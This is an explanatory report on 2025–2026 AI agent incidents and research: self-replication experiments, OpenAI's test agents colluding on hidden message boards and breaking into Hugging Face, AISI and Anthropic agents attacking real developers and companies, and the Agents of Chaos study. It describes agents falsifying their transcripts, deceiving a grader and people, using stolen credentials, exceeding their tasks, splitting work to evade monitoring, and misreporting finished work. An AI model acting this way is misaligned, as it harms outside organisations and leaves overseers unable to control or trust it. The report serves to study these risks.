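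Copying a model should also be easy to notice. Air and colleagues list several signs, including large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning. They say defenders might still miss it because the agents transferred the weights in different ways, set up each copy differently, did things that are routine at companies working with AI, and worked fast. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company needs 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. That median covers attackers who try to stay hidden, so a company might notice a sudden 119-gigabyte transfer much sooner. But the servers that can run such a large model mostly belong to organisations that often move large models. The Toronto worm did nothing to hide itself, but nobody on its network was looking for it, so the experiment does not show how long it would have lasted against an active defence.

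The hardware requirement is the strongest practical objection to Palisade's scenario. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small share of internet servers have suitable GPUs, and think that finding servers an agent can reach and enter would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They reply that capable models are getting smaller and GPUs more common. Renting a GPU able to run Qwen3.6-27B already costs one or two dollars an hour, so an agent with money might not need to break into a server.

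Live Science also quotes a commentator, Casanova-Mazet, who thinks that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". The objections apply less to this point, because Palisade gave successive Claude models the same easy server and the later ones did much better. But the improvement was in installing a copy after an easy break-in. It doesn't show that agents are overcoming the other obstacles as quickly.

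### Whether agents try to copy themselves

There is less evidence on how likely agents are to try to replicate, and it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers managed by software that can start and stop programs on any of them. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. This is a share of models, so it doesn't mean that agents copied themselves in more than half of their runs.

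Replication on such a cluster also needs careful interpretation, because starting extra instances is a normal way to handle a heavy workload. An agent might start too many because it misjudges the demand. That could still be dangerous, since nobody approved the extra copies and they use up resources, but it would not show that the agent wanted to survive or escape. Better evidence would be an agent that kept its copies running after the work had finished, or hid them from the operator.

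Two experiments from 2024 gave models a reason to escape. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to move its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The behaviour depended strongly on what the model had learned about its situation, and these rates do not indicate how often an agent doing ordinary work would do the same.

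AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The 2024 experiments show, however, that the right trigger can lead agents to try to copy themselves.

The refusals in Palisade's experiment offer only limited reassurance. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 77 of 124. But the Qwen models often gave unauthorised access as their reason, so they may have been objecting to the hacking and not to replication. Their refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time on the first server, never on the second, and 78% of the time on the third, and refusals depended heavily on how the researchers described the task.

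Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have a lasting motivation to replicate. They worry that this could change as companies train agents for longer tasks, because an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and has plenty of computing power. This argument is older than language models, and none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would need to compare models before and after such training, in a setting where copying would help with the task but nobody had asked for it.

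### What remains undemonstrated outside the laboratory

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted by Saxton). In METR's 2024 threat model, agents must also pay for their computing power and survive shutdown attempts, and these experiments tested neither. None of them released an agent on the open internet to find its own targets among mostly well-defended machines, and no agent copied the weights of a leading commercial model.

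As with compromised agents, copies multiply only if each one produces more than one other on average. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, each copy would need to attack more than three machines as easy to compromise as Palisade's. At the 6% rate that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had on the third server, it would need to attack about 16. An attempt takes an hour or less, so an undetected copy would be more likely to run out of suitable machines than out of time.

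Household devices would solve that problem but provide little computing power. Criminals have already infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes, with a program called Kimwolf. 华尔街见闻 reports a calculation by Zhou and Freeman that two million such devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of a model. Together, those copies would have only as much computing power as about 40 high-end GPUs.

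Such a network would also grow slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one infected device would still become a million in two months. But to start that growth, an agent would need a model small enough to run on the infected devices and capable enough to take over others. GLM-5.2 was capable enough but too large, so it had to run on a separate server.

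## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing chose to attack Hugging Face, whereas researchers chose the targets in the self-replication experiments. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. This was collusion and not self-replication, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

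Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One was an outside investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The other was OpenAI's technical report, which the company summarises in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on why the agents attacked.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

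The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each names a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Agents were told in the instructions that they would fail if they got in any other way. The test's designers estimated that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the named weakness doesn't allow a break-in, which they had not intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

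The agents had begun leaving messages two months earlier, during much more ordinary work. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in an internal service for installing software, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

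By the next day agents had found new ways to leave messages. The main board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, according to METR, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote on discovering it, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of the board's start, the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent the following days trying to deceive the grader they expected, which did not improve their scores.

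### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research, so the work could continue after the agents that started it were gone.

The newcomer became the busiest coordinator on the board in its first days. It reasoned that it should delegate rather than take responsibility for everything, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents METR examined at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. But no single agent commanded the group. The newcomer sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% two days later as other coordinators emerged.

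The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could own a shared resource, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering and the file vanished, a teammate with a copy announced a countdown for vetoes and replaced the file when none came. The original owner later returned and thanked it. Other attempts were less orderly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, but one acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

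Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to crash part of its own environment and never reported back, and the other agents were warned on the board not to repeat the test.

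The agents sometimes described volunteering as altruism in their reasoning, but many volunteers believed they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag too early. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had invented one type of risky experiment withdrew from its own trial minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since the agents mostly shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and METR did not notice any that used others' work without contributing.

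It is unclear how much the organisation helped. METR thinks the group reached technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some experiments needed one agent to take a risk and others to record the result. But the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination was a distraction.

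### The attack

Hugging Face came up as a place that might store records of earlier tests. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data that it should have kept private. About 20% of the agents on the board had been involved until then, but the proportion soon passed 90%. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers.

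OpenAI reports that the agents eventually did so on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Nobody has explained why, but METR suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model and used keys that the earlier agents had left behind.

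OpenAI's security alert on 19 July was about this last activity. The company connected the attack to its agents the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

### What the agents gave as their reasons

METR had an AI model label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could label an agent with several motives.

| Stated motive | Agents out of 100 |
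|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn about the grader. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on their search for solutions. METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had the correct flag, which OpenAI acknowledges in its summary. An agent could act on either motive without a worked-out plan. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped only that old logs might contain something new.

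Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded it was allowed. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another objected to harming real infrastructure until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the objecting agent took as authorisation.

OpenAI found several agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and left. METR describes an agent that proposed on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. Both were using a computer that the group had broken into. But such ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six of the transcripts METR searched showed an agent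 considering whether to alert a person, and none of those agents tried.

These statements help to classify the case as misalignment rather than compromise. No outsider had redirected the agents, and their instructions ruled out the shortcuts they looked for. They also knew that they were exceeding their task, which meets even Google DeepMind's narrow definition of misalignment. Agents may have mistaken assignments on the board for legitimate instructions, which might explain why some followed orders, but not why others gave them.

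### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI runs hacking tests to find the most a model can do, so it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking. It had invested in software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The agents also received only brief, general instructions, without the warnings to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial coding agents.

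About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These proportions don't show that the internal model was more inclined to attack, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. METR says GPT-5.6 Sol was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply with every request, and understands that the internal model was not one either.

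Some agents also had far more time to think than OpenAI's products allow. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had days to find something it should not do. OpenAI found that agents allowed to use more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the agents use its commercial harness and instructions. The company called the experiments preliminary. If the result holds, the July rates are a poor guide to how an ordinary customer's agent behaves. But a hundredfold drop may not be enough for a large fleet. If one agent in 50 would start probing its surroundings, a fleet of 20,000 would have 400 such agents before the drop and four after it. Even four could matter, because in July one agent's request for help opened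 the main board, and one agent's discovery drew hundreds into the attack.

Agents also behaved this way outside the hacking test. The May messages came from training on tasks such as spreadsheets, and in one of those runs an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to search for the protein file. Dangerous hacking may depend on the unusual conditions of July, but agents had already sent unauthorised messages and used other people's credentials without those conditions.

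### How METR and Redwood investigated

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed researchers and studied the main message board and transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

The investigators lacked transcripts of much of the agents' activity until their third visit. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the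 activity. For the third visit, it supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set.

METR also found on that visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which the smaller set had not revealed. Investigators normally treat a transcript as the record of what an agent did, but they now have to check it against evidence the agent could not alter. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and a successful falsification would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. If both accounts are correct, either those logs differ from the transcripts METR received or OpenAI missed the cases METR found.

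Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free access to it. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a chart. Another described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attacking agent had deliberately given it a harmless-looking label. METR did not notice the analysing agents lying, but was not confident it would have caught a lie.

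The investigators also could not test the main model's motives by rerunning an episode, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

### How independent was it?

METR calls the investigation independent, but OpenAI set many of its terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI also chose the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators could look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the warning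 signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, but readers cannot check this.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote to its report, it writes that it was aware of the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It stands by its conclusions.

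However, METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave it more data after it complained of gaps. The published findings include some that are embarrassing for OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts and the hundreds of agents that knowingly exceeded their task. The terms of its review give little reason to doubt METR's account of the agents' behaviour in that week of July, but they leave OpenAI as the main source on how the behaviour developed and why nobody stopped it sooner.

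### A warning, a misnamed exam cheat or a training error

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, regards the incident as a major warning and possibly the last clear one. The publicly known cases of cheating six months earlier mostly involved single agents that altered a test or looked at its answers. She considers the July incident more than halfway from those cases to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

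The evidence for a jump in scale and cooperation is strong. Cotra's six-month forecast, which ends in February 2027, is less well supported because it assumes that the next jump will be as large and that agents will start hiding from people. In July the agents tried to fool an automatic grader and evade security software, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. Cotra notes that they were not trying hard to be stealthy, and thinks they easily could have been.

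Others object that "rogue" is the wrong word for agents that were trying too hard to pass a test. The leading coordinator's behaviour supports this objection, since it joined the attack in case Hugging Face's computers were connected to its test and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But trying to pass the test explains how the group formed better than it explains everything its members did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help unfamiliar agents that had different tasks, and one observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

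The objection also concerns the agents' motive, but METR's term "rogue deployment" is about control. OpenAI knew that the agents were running and could have shut them down, so the group only partly fits the term. But the agents' code ran on Hugging Face's servers without the company's permission, and trying to do well in a test did not make the intrusion less harmful.

OpenAI's explanation starts with its training, which teaches models to split up work among subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this, learning that working with other agents helps even when the tool is missing. In rare cases during training, they used improvised channels, and training then reinforced the habit. The internal model was also in training during the weeks when the first message board was open. Over one of its training runs, the overall rate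 of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. Attempts to probe the systems around the task also became much more common, and some of these attempts had earned rewards.

This account explains why agents that had never met trusted each other so readily. It rests on a trend in one training run, which OpenAI's monitors measured afterwards, when OpenAI already knew what to look for. A better test would be to train two similar models, only one with the collaboration tool, and compare how often each sets up its own channels. If OpenAI is right, a more secure test environment would solve only part of the problem. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

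### Findings since August

The August reports did not establish whether Hugging Face was an isolated case. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites, where the agents had left messages for one another.

OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and publishing what it finds. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called the July attack the most severe case of its kind. The company said it had first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, but now attributed it to models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that in other cases agents bypassed access controls or used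 exposed credentials. It also describes a milder type, which OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's sites that someone then has to clean up. On 25 September OpenAI added that agents had sent some of its training and test data to outside services.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by the next day. A notice may concern anything from a break-in to a few lines of stray text, so the total doesn't mean there were 100 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The notices show that the seven days METR examined were part of a longer history, and the review was still under way.

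## Other incidents and field studies of agents on live systems

Other tests besides OpenAI's also reached the outside world in the summer of 2026. Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies, and AISI caught an agent trying to trick programmers into accepting malicious code. In other cases, human attackers chose the targets, or researchers provoked agents to see how they would fail.

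### AISI's test and the fake programmers

In late July 2026 AISI compared two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skill, in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI, like OpenAI, had switched off the filters against dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

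Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, as did 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The nine runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

In that effort, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, and it invented several identities to press one of them into approving the change. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that it then swapped in a new malicious version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted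 hidden instructions meant to compromise other AI coding tools.

The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The operator had not approved this coordination either, though it was far less organised than the message boards at OpenAI.

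On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, three days after the activity began. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself.

AISI notes that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape a sandbox, and that it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended, so the errors explain only part of the misbehaviour.

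It is also unclear whether the main agent understood that its targets were real. In written reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent thought it more likely than not that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. Its cover-up doesn't settle the question, because an agent might hide its tracks from a simulated person as well as from a real one. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

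### Claude models that attacked real companies

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so there were three incidents, each with a different victim.

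In each test, the agent's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly described this as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

In one test, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the intended target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, it identified the company as real at some point but continued the attack.

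In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

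An internal research model caused the third incident. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company had no connection with the exercise and stopped.

In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review turned up nothing else as severe. Like METR's investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic's relied on a model to recognise misconduct by a related model.

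In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had revised this view. Its researchers showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during the attack, one at a time and without context, to other instances of the same model. These instances were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

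The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So the false statement about the internet, the lack of instructions about which targets were allowed, and the models' tendency to keep going all contributed to the attacks.

To compare newer models, Anthropic built a similar test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the two newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to predict from this test what they would do on the real internet.

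Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR on wider terms than OpenAI's. METR gets eight weeks, with the option of more, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### A German wiki and an Australian statistics portal

Before the Hugging Face attack, other OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents used the site to share tips on cheating at their tasks, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. Unlike the Hugging Face attackers, they had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from anything, according to Fortune (2026).

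According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Two weeks later, activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents began making backup copies whose names started with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

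Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names among the posters, which isn't the number of agents, since an agent could use several names. Some names imitated others. The researchers who found the wiki, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue* (2026), describe an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's.

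One of the agents' backup pages had a title about construction wages, which suggests that at least some agents were answering research questions. Ars Technica, however, thought the agents were probably taking a hacking test.

OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters published the story. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had known for weeks. The researchers suspect that staff knew much earlier, because the edits stopped soon after visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. If OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, it knew more than ten weeks before the public did. The agents may instead have stopped because their test ended.

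*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the episode similar to cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI also denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

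A second delay was in notifying the Australian government. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up statistics about Australia for an internal evaluation when a public health-statistics portal repeatedly blocked its requests. The agent got around the blocks and accessed non-public files. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The files held no known personal information, and the government has since published the data. The agency that runs the portal was also investigating whether the agent had written files to an internal server.

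Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group of volunteers searching for more places where agents meet traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts, and nobody has yet linked most of the sites to a company.

### Agents in human hands

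In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and estimated that agents did 80% to 90% of the work. Anderson explains that the attackers had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different subagent, so that neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign as a whole. The earlier experiment in which people divided a harmful programming task between two models had shown that splitting up a task could work. The case is misuse, because the agents were serving their operators, and it is little evidence of what agents do when nobody directs them to attack.

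A year later, attackers were running agents with freely available software. In late October and early November 2026, an agent spent two weeks trying to break into Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes a burst of about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, part of a campaign spread across more than 40 throwaway accounts so that no one could see its full extent from any single account. The attack failed, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. The attackers wanted credentials that would let them run two leading AI models at someone else's expense.

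Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, reports that Spain's data protection authority is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data.

WorkOS, which makes software for developers, also seemed at first to have suffered an ordinary attack. On 30 October 2026 an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a company system, and WorkOS found that someone had copied customer records in bulk. After WorkOS announced the breach, a security researcher took responsibility, saying that an agent had escaped from a sandbox during a hacking test and was never meant to touch WorkOS. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's records to the company's logs. That confirms who ran the agent, but the researcher's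 account is the only evidence of the escape, and neither side has explained how it happened.

The agent ran on ARTEX, a hacking framework that a China-linked group has reportedly used against about 200 organisations. If the researcher had kept quiet, investigators might well have blamed criminals or a foreign state.

### Agents of Chaos

All these cases came to light by accident or after the fact. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead describe a deliberate test in February 2026, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to a chat server shared with other people and agents. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions.

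The paper presents eleven case studies. In some, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information or passed unsafe habits on to other agents. In others, agents reported that they had finished a job when they had not.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. She later asked it to delete the email that contained the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email account. Ash was right to seek approval before such a drastic step, but it asked her rather than its owner. After asking her twice to confirm, it reset the account and lost access to its mail. It never properly checked that the secret was gone.

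The agents were much less independent than those at OpenAI. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to act alone. Vague orders also caused trouble. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, reasoning that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. They also ignored the agent software's security advice against giving strangers direct access to an agent. The study therefore shows what can happen to owners who ignore that advice, as some surely will.

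### The cases compared

| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed | What stopped it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Misaligned; some prompts also faulty | AISI's security staff and a GitHub user | The maintainer refused the code; AISI ended the runs | None found |
| Anthropic's tests | Misaligned; also wrongly told that there was no internet | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | One model stopped itself; PyPI removed the malicious software | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records |
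| German wiki | Misaligned | A moderator, then outside researchers | Probably OpenAI | Vandalised pages and a long clean-up |
| Australian portal | Misaligned | OpenAI, about two months later | Not known | Access to non-public files, none very sensitive |
| GTG-1002 | Misuse by human attackers | Anthropic | Anthropic's intervention | Espionage against about 30 targets |
| WorkOS | Unclear; possibly a sandbox escape | An employee | The copying ended before WorkOS closed the tool | Copied customer contacts and support records |
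| Agents of Chaos | Mostly compromised, through requests from non-owners | The researchers | The owners, and the end of the study | Confined to the laboratory |

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against lumping the test incidents together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment and AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic and Meta left access open by mistake. Meta had disclosed that one of its models used such a connection to exploit a weakness at another company. The common factor, in Martin's view, is that nobody was monitoring the tests.

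Researchers disagree on how much the incidents reveal about the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks that talk of agents going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replies that similar behaviour has now appeared at several developers, all with strong financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's explanation fits the capture exercises at Anthropic well, but it doesn't cover the Australian case, in which OpenAI had asked for statistics, not a break-in. Hobbhahn's point fits that case better, though the developers train their models in similar ways and may be making the same mistake.

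### The limits of incident reports

Most of the misaligned agents were taking tests with some safeguards off, and many had been told to break into something. How often agents do such things in ordinary use is unknown, and dividing incidents by runs doesn't measure it. The six runs in Anthropic's first review amount to about one in 23,500. Dividing the seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the second search gives one in 69 million, but fewer than 2% of those transcripts showed signs of internet access. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had internet access and couldn't reach its intended target.

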